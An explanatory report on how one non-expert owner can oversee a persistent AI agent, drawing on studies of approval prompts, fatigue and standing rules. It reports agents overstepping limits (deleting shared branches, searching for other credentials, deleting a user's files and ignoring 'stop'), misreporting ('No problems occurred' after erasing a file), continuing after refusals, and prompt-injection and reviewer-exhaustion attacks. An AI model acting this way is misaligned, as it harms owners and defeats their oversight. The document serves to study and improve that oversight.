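# What oversight one non-expert can exercise over a persistent AI agent

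## What does the owner of a persistent agent have to oversee?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out tasks by operating other software, whereas a chatbot answers questions and leaves any action to the user. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives the example of email. A chatbot helps with the wording, but an agent can read a colleague's message, work out what its user might want to say and send the reply.

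An agent acts through tool calls, each of which is a single operation in other software, such as opening a web page, sending a message or deleting a file. The model writes a request, and the surrounding software executes it and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next call. Answering one email may take four calls to search the inbox, open the message, check the calendar and send the reply. Only the last call changes anything, so most safeguards treat calls that read information differently from calls that change something.

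A persistent agent keeps its access, memory and tasks between sessions and acts without waiting for a prompt each time. Its owner sets it up, is the person it acts for and is the only one who oversees it. Once the owner has signed in to an account, the agent can use that account at any hour from then on. Its memory also lets earlier remarks affect what it does later. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the company's agent, Muse, can act on details that a person mentioned only once and keeps working after the person closes the app.

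Many of an agent's runs begin without any instruction from the owner that day. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* describes three triggers for Google's agent: a scheduled time, the arrival of an email that matches a filter, and news on a chosen topic. The agent runs in Google's cloud, so it keeps working while the owner's phone and computer are off. With an email trigger, whoever writes to the owner decides when the agent starts and supplies some of the text it reads. In July 2026 Google allowed each subscriber 50 active schedules, which would produce 1,200 runs a day if they all ran hourly. Google's limits on computing use would probably reduce that number, but even a small fraction of it is more than a busy person can follow.

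### The products in late 2026

Gizmodo credits OpenClaw, an open-source program, with starting the enthusiasm for personal agents. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February 2026 and the project moved to a foundation, according to MK in *Your AI agent will run your errands*. The owner installs OpenClaw on a home computer or a cheap rented server and connects it to messaging apps, a calendar, email and files. Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru, uses it to summarise the previous day's important mail and to vacuum particular rooms at home. People can run open-source software without registering, so OpenClaw's owners are hard to count reliably.

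Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and published *Meet Muse* (2026) when it opened the agent to the European Union on 7 December. Muse has a browser on a computer in Meta's cloud, connects to email and other apps the owner picks, and pays through Link, a service of the payments company Stripe. Most people can use it for free. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* lists the paid tiers at $20 and $100 a month.

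Muse also has the clearest figures on use, though all of them come from Meta. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reported in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts in the first month and a half. According to Сизов's *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that about 25% of those who had set up a Muse used it daily, which would be roughly 2.5 million people. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal data from a few weeks after the launch showing that more than 3 million people prompted Muse each week and more than 4 million used it in some way. So roughly a million people used the agent in a given week without prompting it.

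OpenAI launched its Dots agents on 29 September 2026. Each has its own cloud computer and works around the clock, and owners can connect it to more than 4,000 apps, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch post. On 2 December, OpenAI extended Dots to Plus subscribers worldwide and opened them to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to its post *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

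Google introduced Gemini Spark in May 2026 and renamed it Tasks in October (Steele, 2026, *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses*). On 17 November, the company made it free in the US, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and India (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). Tasks works across Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Sheets. In the US it can also phone businesses, sign in to websites with stored passwords and pay by card, according to Rijo (2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*). Google's figure of "hundreds of millions of people" counts everyone who can now use the feature, whether or not they do.

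Rivals are arriving quickly. *Profoundly Proactive* (Siegler, 2026) adds GrokBot, Copilot, the start-up Instinct and Anthropic's Duet to the list. The typical owner has also changed. An OpenClaw owner had to be able to install a server program, while Meta advertises Muse with the words "no technical experience required".

### One day, six tasks

Suppose an owner has connected an agent to her email, calendar and payment card. The errands that follow resemble ones that Google, Meta and OpenAI advertise, but the mishap is invented.

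Her work began some weeks earlier, when she chose which accounts the agent could reach, wrote its schedules and gave it general instructions. If she had picked OpenClaw, she would also have had to secure the computer it runs on. Errors at this stage are misconfigurations, settings that expose the agent to outsiders or give it more power than its task needs. Many agents also read a text file that sets out how they should behave and what they should not do without asking. MK describes such files and adds that they work "if all works well". These instructions depend on the model following them, whereas containment consists of technical limits on what the agent can reach or spend, which hold whatever the agent or the owner decides.

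The owner next granted her agent permissions. A standing rule covers a whole class of later actions and is set to allow, ask or never. Muse's owners can let it read mail without letting it send any, and Axios reports that they can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. This owner lets her agent read everything and rearrange her calendar freely, but it must ask before it sends a message or spends money.

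At seven in the morning, the agent goes through its owner's mail, calendar and documents and sends her a list of priorities. It doesn't ask for approval because it only reads them. At twenty past ten, a message from her manager triggers a second run. The agent drafts a reply and sends an approval prompt, a request that pauses it until she allows or denies the action. She is in a meeting and has to judge from her phone whether the recipient, wording and attachment are right. Around noon, the agent sends another prompt, proposing to request a refund under a shop's price-match policy because the television she bought there a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. In the afternoon, it asks for approval to buy a charger. Google's agent also asks for confirmation before it presses "Buy", according to Europa Press' *El agente Gemini Spark de Google ahora se llama 'Tasks'* (2026).

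The same measures apply whether a person or a machine reviews an agent's requests. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops, and the miss rate is the share that gets through. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops. An owner who approves everything has a false alarm rate of zero, but also a catch rate of zero. Repeated prompts push people toward this through approval fatigue, a decline in attention that leads them to approve requests without judging them. Meta's executives told Axios that they had this danger in mind when they decided which of Muse's actions need approval.

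When a standing rule lets an agent act without asking, its owner has to notice any trouble herself. Suppose the agent finds two appointments that clash and moves the dentist appointment to another week. Her calendar rule covers the change, so no prompt appears, but the appointment was for her son, who has a toothache. Muse offers its owners a complete record of what it has done and what it plans to do, though an owner who doesn't open it may not learn of the change until she arrives at the surgery.

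To stop the agent, the owner has to know what each control does. According to Google's July help page, turning Spark off pauses every schedule, but if she cancels the subscription, she loses access while tasks already in progress run to their end. She could also pause only the schedule at fault, or disconnect only the calendar. She then has to repair the damage by ringing the dentist, apologising, and changing the rule so that it does not happen again. She can't take back a sent email, but some purchases are easier to reverse because Link covers Muse's owners for no-fee returns on eligible ones.

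The software guides an owner through setting up the agent and granting permission, and interrupts her when a request needs her judgment. It gives her much less help with noticing problems, stopping the agent and repairing damage, which she usually has to do on her own initiative and at times she can't predict. The sums involved can matter to a household. Сизов reports that Zuckerberg told analysts that more than a quarter of the engaged Muse users who bought things through the agent spent over $200 per purchase on average.

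### Why an agent does harm

The invented dentist's appointment was an honest mistake. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists honest mistakes as one of four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The post is by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and is about the company's agent for programmers. The examples come from software work but apply fairly easily to a household.

An overeager agent understands the goal and tries to help, but takes a step the user would not have approved. One user at Anthropic asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a software project), and it deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another agent hit a login error and began searching files for other credentials to use. An agent asked to "tidy my inbox" at home could overstep in the same way.

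In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a private one. Anthropic also describes a case between the two. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although that job might have belonged to somebody else.

Prompt injection is text planted in something the agent reads that diverts it from its owner's task. An agent with access to a mailbox is exposed to this because anyone who knows the address can send it text.

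The remaining cause is a model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote, at the time of its Claude 4.6 models, that it tests every model for this before release but did not see it in practice. This is the developer's judgement of its own product, and it may not apply to later models.

Overreach is the wider term for any action beyond what the owner asked for, whatever the cause. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz describes two ways it could happen: agents could "be taken advantage of" or could themselves go beyond what people tell them to do. He refuses to give Muse or Dots his email or bank details.

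An owner sees the agent's actions, their results and any explanation the agent gives. How much she can learn from these depends on the cause of the agent's behaviour. The judgements in this table are inferences from what she can see, not experimental findings.

| Cause | What the owner sees | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | A sensible-looking step towards her own goal | Comparing the step with what she actually asked for |
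| Honest mistake | The right kind of action on the wrong thing | Facts that she knows and the agent does not, such as whose appointment it was |
| Prompt injection | An action that serves none of her tasks, or a familiar one with a new recipient | The oddness of the action; she may never open the message that holds the planted text |
| A model's own goal | Possibly nothing unusual, otherwise any of the above | A pattern across many actions, which one owner is unlikely to collect |

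So the owner can often tell that something is wrong, but much less often why. The cause hardly matters for blocking an action, which Anthropic's engineers say is the defence in all four cases, but it matters a good deal for the repair. After a mistake, the owner can correct an instruction. After a prompt injection, she may need to change passwords and assume that a stranger has read her mail. If the model itself is at fault, there is nothing in the settings to fix. Axios mentions Summer Yue, a Meta employee who published an account of an OpenClaw agent deleting her files after she gave it access to her email. Missing files are easy to recognise as harm, but they look the same whatever the cause.

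### What a company has that an owner lacks

A company can spread the six tasks over several people. Security staff and administrators can set up the agent and decide most permissions, and the employee who uses it starts from those settings. OpenAI's release notes for business and education customers describe a console where administrators set defaults for the whole organisation, review which users have connected an outside application and disable that application's access. OpenAI's shared agents for teams work within permissions and controls that the organisation sets. OpenAI's *Introducing the Admin plugin for ChatGPT Work and Codex* (2026) describes a tool that lets administrators ask about activity across the workspace and change settings in the same conversation. An individual owner has to be both administrator and user, so nobody else checks a permission that she grants in a hurry.

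Companies can also have a second reviewer check an agent's actions before they cause serious damage. In software teams, a colleague commonly reads a change before it enters the shared code, and Anthropic's default rules stop its agent from bypassing that step. The consumer counterpart is an automatic reviewer, a separate AI model that allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. Muse has one called Sentinel. The owner knows what she meant by "tidy my inbox", so she can judge better than an automatic reviewer or a security department whether an action fits that request, provided she sees it in time.

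A company's agents can still do harm, and a three-person firm may have no more security staff than a family does. Even at Anthropic, which has extensive expertise, agents uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and attempted changes to a live database. But staff noticed, recorded the cases in an incident log and used them to design rules to prevent future ones. An individual owner has no such log to learn from, so a failure that happens to one owner in a thousand is new to the person it happens to.

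## Do people stop a dangerous action when the agent asks first?

An approval prompt protects the owner only if she refuses the requests that would harm her. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 86% of more than a thousand people approved a plainly dangerous command. Research on attention and on older software warnings helps explain why so many did.

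### Radar operators, phone permissions and browser warnings

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that Norman Mackworth began studying in 1943 why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. He later had people watch a clock hand for rare irregularities, and they detected fewer as time went on. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and *Beyond detection rate* traces the first report of it to the clock task.

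Rarity alone also makes people miss more of what they are looking for. Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target in a series of trials. When the share of trials that contained a target was cut from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of targets instead of 7%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. People could tell targets from other items about as well when targets were rare, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices in this respect, so training alone would probably not solve the problem for an owner. The effect was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right,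 probably because the feedback nearly always confirmed that there had been no target. An owner gets roughly similar feedback each time she approves a request and nothing bad follows.

Mind wandering may explain many of the misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked them whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare. Searching for letters is very different from reading an agent's requests, so this research suggests what to expect from owners but can't establish how often they would catch a dangerous request.

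Studies of software are closer to the owner's situation. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported that 17% of participants paid attention to the list of permissions their phone displayed before installing an app.

People took some browser warnings much more seriously than others. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) reports how Chrome and Firefox users responded to more than 25 million warnings. They clicked through only 9% to 23% of the warnings about malicious or fraudulent sites, depending on the browser and the type of warning, but 70.2% of Chrome's SSL warnings, which appear when the browser can't confirm a website's identity.

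Warnings about malicious sites are almost always right, whereas an SSL warning often means only that a server is misconfigured. But false alarms don't fully explain the click-through rates, because Firefox users clicked through only 33% of SSL warnings. One possible reason for the difference between the browsers, according to Akhawe and Felt, is that Chrome repeated the warning at every visit, while Firefox remembered a user's decision about a site.

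Like Chrome's SSL warnings, an agent's approval prompts appear often and usually concern something harmless. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a person using an agent has to pursue her own goal and judge the safety of each step at the same time. If she refuses a step, she delays the task she wanted done.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

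Anthropic wanted to know whether an automatic reviewer could safely replace approval prompts in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, so their own files and projects were never at risk. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

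Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. If people who click quickly also get through more prompts, some of the difference comes from their habits rather than fatigue. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or how it decided when the command would appear.

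Fatigue is also the smaller part of the problem. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If an owner behaved as they did, she would approve most dangerous commands even if she were never fatigued.

She might well behave differently. Anthropic published the result in the post that announced automatic review as the default, so it had an interest in a low human score. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, and research on browser warnings suggests this matters. In one experiment that Akhawe and Felt describe, 36% of the people who entered their own bank passwords clicked through a warning, compared with 53% of all participants, including those who played a role with invented passwords. In another experiment, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to click through, because they felt safe there or wanted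 to complete the task.

Other features of the study made the testers' job easier than an owner's. They knew someone was watching their work. The command was clearly dangerous, while a harmful request in real life may look ordinary. The testers were also more expert than most owners. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, quotes a chart caption describing them as "paid developers". Willison accepts that constant approval requests wear people down, and he asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

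These influences work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured how large they are for agents. Even if having her own money and files at stake doubled the catch rate, nearly three-quarters of the dangerous commands would still get through.

Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused harmless prompts, so the study has no false alarm rate. Readers need that rate to interpret the 13.6% catch rate, because a tester who refused one prompt in seven at random would have done about as well.

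*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher catch rate from a smaller experiment. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents and purchasing, which are closer to an owner's errands than programming is. The 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the action, approved 55% of the unsafe requests. They caught the other 45%, about three times the rate of Anthropic's testers.

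Half of the requests in this experiment were malicious, so participants never sat through a long run of harmless prompts. Based on the research on rare targets, we would expect a higher catch rate under those conditions. But the two experiments also differ in their tasks, participants and prompts, so the gap can't be attributed to rarity alone. An owner is closer to Anthropic's testers in this respect, because dangerous requests will probably be a tiny fraction of what she sees.

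*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 non-experts using a simulated day of an assistant's work, and the participants explicitly approved most of the assistant's overreach.

### Why people reject plans but approve steps

Anthropic reports that ordinary Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. We can't tell from this rate alone whether they are paying attention. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of prompts, almost as many as someone who approved every prompt without reading it.

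When Claude Code presents a plan for approval rather than a single command, users reject it 39% of the time, so they are quite willing to tell the agent that it is wrong. A plan describes the work in terms of what the user wants, so she can compare it with her intention, whereas a single command is a small technical step whose connection to her goal may be hard to see.

Part of the difference may be that plans deserve rejection more often than commands do. A plan can be safe and still not be what the user had in mind, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes. The 39% therefore shows that people engage with plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous one.

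The contrast suggests that an owner would do better making a few decisions about whole errands than many about individual tool calls. She can judge a proposal such as "Return the television and buy it again at the lower price", but approving it would not protect her if the agent later departed from the plan, for instance because of text planted in a shop's email. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers made a similar mistake, treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

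### What a prompt leaves out

Some dangerous requests look harmless even to a person who reads every word. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in one supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

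The user allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file name looks normal. The breach happened several steps earlier, when the agent put the wrong data in the file, but a conventional prompt shows only the next step. To catch the breach, the user would have to remember her original restriction and open the attachment.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better prompts would help by giving four groups different displays. The first group saw a conventional prompt. The second also saw the exact details of the tool call. The third saw all of this plus the user's original instructions and a complete log of the agent's steps. The fourth saw the same facts as the third, but the display connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. The table gives the results as catch and false alarm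 rates.

| Display | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact details of the call | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| With instructions and full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| With steps connected and effect stated | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and it is uncertain whether organising that information helped further. After statistical adjustment, the last display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

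People took about twice as long to decide with the better displays, and they also refused more harmless requests. At 33 seconds each, someone who receives 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them, compared with 27 minutes for conventional prompts. An owner who bought an agent to save time is unlikely to do that. Even with the best display, people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, although half the requests they saw were malicious.

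Reports of real damage show the same lack of information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Some describe actual harm, others a possible attack or a weakness. It found that the user's review of the agent's actions, or the lack of it, contributed to the problem in 105 of them.

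In 80 reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically. Zhong and colleagues explain that users accept the risk of switching off the prompts because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt did not tell the user enough to make a sensible decision. A report could fall into both groups.

One of their examples comes from Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers. A user asked it to replace one word in a file. Codex asked the user to approve a line of code that would check that the file existed, edit it and search the result. Someone who doesn't write such code would struggle to find the part that changes the file. The prompt also included an option that, with one click, would approve the command and let Codex use the same editing program for later edits without asking.

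Short commands can be just as hard to judge. "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file setup.py contains. A prompt to approve a software build doesn't show that one of the components will read the user's login keys. Even an expert would have to inspect the files the command uses, and the prompt gives her no particular reason to do so.

These reports can't show how often approval fails, because few people would post about an approval prompt that worked. The 105 cases therefore don't mean that user review fails 36% of the time. The reports also concern programmers' agents, which work largely through typed commands. An agent for household errands can describe an action in ordinary language, which is easier to read.

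Plain language also has a weakness if the agent writes the description, because the owner is relying on the system she is supposed to check. A planted instruction may already have misled it. In one of the reports, an agent wrote "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the facts in their display from a separate record of the agent's calls.

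### How software practitioners say they decide

Some people who use agents professionally skim permission requests or approve them by default. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a later survey of 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

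About 77% said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, and it works when a dangerous request looks unusual. It gives little protection against a request like the one to send report.csv, which resembles the many harmless ones before it.

A third of respondents said they had come to pay less attention to permission requests over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. A different interviewee often approved requests without much thought because of a deadline.

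All of this is self-reported, and people may well overestimate how careful they are. In the survey, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. Nearly half of the survey respondents said they read requests carefully, yet only about 17% of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command even early in a session. The respondents and testers were different people doing different work, so this gap is only suggestive. Some testers may also have read and recognised the command but approved it anyway because they were in a test environment.

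Nearly 59% of the survey's respondents, who use agents at work and know something about software, said they would never grant an agent access to email or other personal information. Many owners of persistent agents grant that access on the first day, because an agent can't sort their mail without it. They then depend on approval prompts to prevent the harm that most of the respondents would avoid by withholding access.

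Even a correct refusal may not stop an agent from pursuing the same result. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which was supposed to ask for permission. After a while it stopped asking and carried on with the work, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new approach respected the earlier refusals. Agents often try another method when a person blocks one. That is useful if the owner objects only to the method, but if she objects to the result, she has to say so explicitly. A "deny" button usually doesn't let her specify which one she is refusing.

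### How many prompts can one person judge?

If attention runs out, a developer could protect people by asking them less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, offers a simple mathematical model of this idea. It gives the probability that a reviewer catches a dangerous action as

r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

where l is the number of prompts so far and C is the reviewer's capacity, the number she can judge before she begins to tire. The reviewer is perfect up to C. After that, her catch rate falls by two percentage points with every prompt until it reaches 20%, where it stays.

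Suppose that C is 25. The owner catches any dangerous action among the first 25 prompts. Her catch rate then falls steadily to 20% at the 65th prompt and stays there. If one dangerous action appears at random among 100 prompts, her chance of catching it is her average catch rate over all 100. The first 25 prompts add 25 to the sum, the next 40 add 23.6 and the last 35 add 7, for a total of 55.6. She therefore catches the dangerous action about 56% of the time.

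Now suppose a filter examines the 100 requests first, forwards 25 to the owner, and handles the rest without her. It forwards 90% of the dangerous actions and lets the other 10% go ahead. The owner never exceeds her capacity and catches every dangerous action she sees. The combined catch rate is 90%, a large improvement even though she reviews a quarter as many requests.

That result depends heavily on the assumption that a fresh reviewer catches 100% of dangerous actions, which Turan acknowledges is optimistic. Anthropic's testers caught about 17% early in a session. With that figure in place of 100%, the result with the filter falls to 0.9 × 0.17, or about 15%. Scaling the whole curve by the same factor lowers the result without a filter to about 9.5%.

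| | Perfect fresh reviewer | Fresh reviewer who catches 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Owner sees all 100 requests | 56% | 9.5% |
| Filter forwards 25 requests and 90% of dangers | 90% | 15% |

The filter improves the owner's results by the same proportion in both columns, but in the second she still approves most of the dangerous actions. Out of 100 dangerous actions, the filter would let 10 go ahead and she would approve about 75 of the remaining 90. A perfect filter would raise the combined rate only from 15% to 17%. Helping her judge the requests she sees could raise it much more. If she caught 76% of dangerous requests, as people did with the best display in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the combined rate would be about 68%. However, half of the requests in that experiment were malicious, so 76% is probably too high for everyday use.

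Turan assumed the curve rather than fitting it to measurements of people, and nobody knows whether a typical owner's capacity is 10 prompts, 25 or 50. Anthropic's two figures are consistent with some decline, but they can't show where it begins or how steep it is. The table's percentages illustrate how the parts of the problem interact and are not forecasts.

Turan also used the model in a simulation with 125 programming actions, many of them deliberately difficult. An AI model scored the risk of the actions that simple rules could not settle, and the simulated reviewer had a capacity of 25. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best setting sent the reviewer 64% of the actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Asking less often made the simulated system safer, but as Turan points out, this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire,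 so it is not independent evidence that they do.

If people tire in this way, an attacker could exploit it. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker surrounded one malicious action with harmless ones to exhaust the reviewer. Against a cautious system that asked the reviewer to approve 88% of harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. Against a system that asked about only 26% of them, the attack didn't succeed until there were roughly 100. Someone who can start an owner's agent by emailing her might be able to try the same thing, if each email led to another approval prompt.

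Most owners will receive prompts more slowly than programmers do. The invented owner with the dentist's appointment had three in a day and would need more than two weeks to reach 50. Turan's model has no term for rest, so it predicts that she would be as tired by then as someone who had answered 50 in an afternoon. That seems unlikely, but the experiments by Anthropic and by Hossain and colleagues covered single sessions, so they didn't measure how much attention returns overnight. Some practitioners did become less careful over time, which suggests that some of the loss lasts.

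Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI systems also weakens the skills people need to oversee them. They draw on Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", in which an operator gets less practice as a system does more by itself, and so is less prepared to step in when it fails. Their position paper reports no new experiment and takes much of its evidence from other uses of AI and automation. They recommend deliberate pauses that make people think, training to recognise fatigue, and rotating the people who oversee an agent. A developer could add the pauses to an owner's app, but an owner who oversees her agent alone has nobody to rotate with.

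## Do rules set in advance protect a non-expert better?

An owner who tires of approval prompts could set rules in advance instead. One spending rule could replace hundreds of prompts about chargers and train tickets, and she could write it when she isn't busy. She would be deciding about consequences she understands, such as money leaving her account or a message going out in her name. A rule set to "never" would also apply while she is asleep.

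A rule set in advance works only if software outside the model enforces it. Summer Yue told her OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting without confirming and continued after she told it to stop. Yan describes the case in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which tested enforced rules on people who don't work in software.

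### An 18-action day under three designs

The experiment took place in August 2026 with 113 US adults. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of morning email, a trip to the airport and evening errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions served the day's stated goals, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass that nobody had requested. The prompts described each action in plain language and gave the amount, recipient or data involved.

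Thirty-four people approved or denied every action themselves. For another 44, an automatic reviewer allowed the actions it judged to fit the request and asked the person about the rest. The remaining 35 began by writing four standing rules on spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Person approves every action | Automatic reviewer asks about some | Person's own standing rules |
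|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% interval: 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with an automatic reviewer, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The assistant completed most of the required actions under all three designs.

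Rules reduced the number of prompts by about 40% compared with approving everything. But writing them took time, and the overall saving of 13 seconds was too small to distinguish from chance. Yan expects the saving to grow over longer use, since people write the rules only once.

### Most of the rules said "ask"

Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. Choosing "ask" settles nothing in advance, because the owner still has to judge each action when the prompt arrives, with all the weaknesses that approval prompts have.

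The 35 rule writers lost protection mainly by approving overreach when prompted, and their few "allow" rules did little damage. They faced 245 overreach actions. Their "never" rules blocked 31, their "allow" rules let 15 through, and their "ask" rules turned the other 199 into prompts, of which they approved 133, or 67%. People who were asked about every action approved 40% of the overreach. If the rule writers had approved their prompts at that rate, they would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, roughly as much as the people without rules.

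Three of the seven actions show how much the approval rates varied. The last column covers only people whose rule was "ask", because nobody else in that group saw a prompt.

| Overreach action | Approved by people who judged every action | Approved after the automatic reviewer asked | Approved by people with an "ask" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
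| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Some of the difference probably comes from who was left to answer prompts. A person who cares a lot about privacy may choose "never" for private data and so never see a prompt about it, which leaves the more permissive people to decide. But this can't explain the whole gap. Even if we count as refusals all the actions that the rule writers never saw, they still approved 54% of the overreach, compared with 40% and 46% in the other groups. Writing a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, but this is a guess, because Yan didn't collect their reasons.

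A firm rule would have helped most with private data. Both private-data actions were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without stopping anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. If all 35 had, and had done everything else the same, the share of overreach blocked would have risen from 39.6% to 54%, about the same as with the automatic reviewer. They couldn't have known this when they wrote the rule, and a real owner who forbids all access to private information would also prevent her agent from sorting her mail.

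One reason for choosing "ask" is that the categories were broad. An owner who wants the airport ride but not the lounge pass can't express that with a single rule about spending. Before the simulated day, participants had judged two example actions in each category. In 53 of the 66 cases where someone's two answers differed, the rule for that category became "ask".

Participants did not hold very firmly to their earlier wishes either. In 56 cases, a prompt proposed a kind of overreach that the participant had said beforehand the assistant should never commit, and the participant approved it in 24.

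### A correct warning that people overruled

The automatic reviewer referred all seven overreach actions to participants, but only three of the 11 required ones. Participants knew that it referred uncertain cases, yet they approved 142 of the 308 referred overreach actions (46%).

If the reviewer had blocked everything it was unsure about, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also the airport ride the user had asked for. Letting the person decide allowed the ride, but also nearly half of the overreach.

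Participants also rated their sense of control highly under all three designs, with no reliable difference between them, although the groups were small enough that a modest difference could have gone undetected. Even the people who blocked the least overreach still felt in control. An owner therefore can't judge whether her settings work by how in control she feels.

### Unrequested actions that people may have wanted

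Yan counted an action as overreach if the day's tasks didn't call for it, but people sometimes welcome help they didn't request. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, and many may have thought it was a good idea. If that call is excluded, the approval rates for overreach prompts fall to 32% for people who judged every action, 40% for those with an automatic reviewer and 61% for those with their own rules. The order of the three groups stays the same, although some people may have wanted the travel insurance too.

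The money and messages were also invented, and the session took about 11 minutes. Someone who let a fictional assistant read invented messages might still refuse to let a real one read her own.

The groups were only partly random because Yan assigned the first recruits to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the group that wrote rules. Among the original recruits, the rule writers blocked 25 points less overreach than the people asked to approve each action and 19 points less than those with an automatic reviewer. The gap therefore didn't come from the extra recruits, but this check includes only 16 rule writers.

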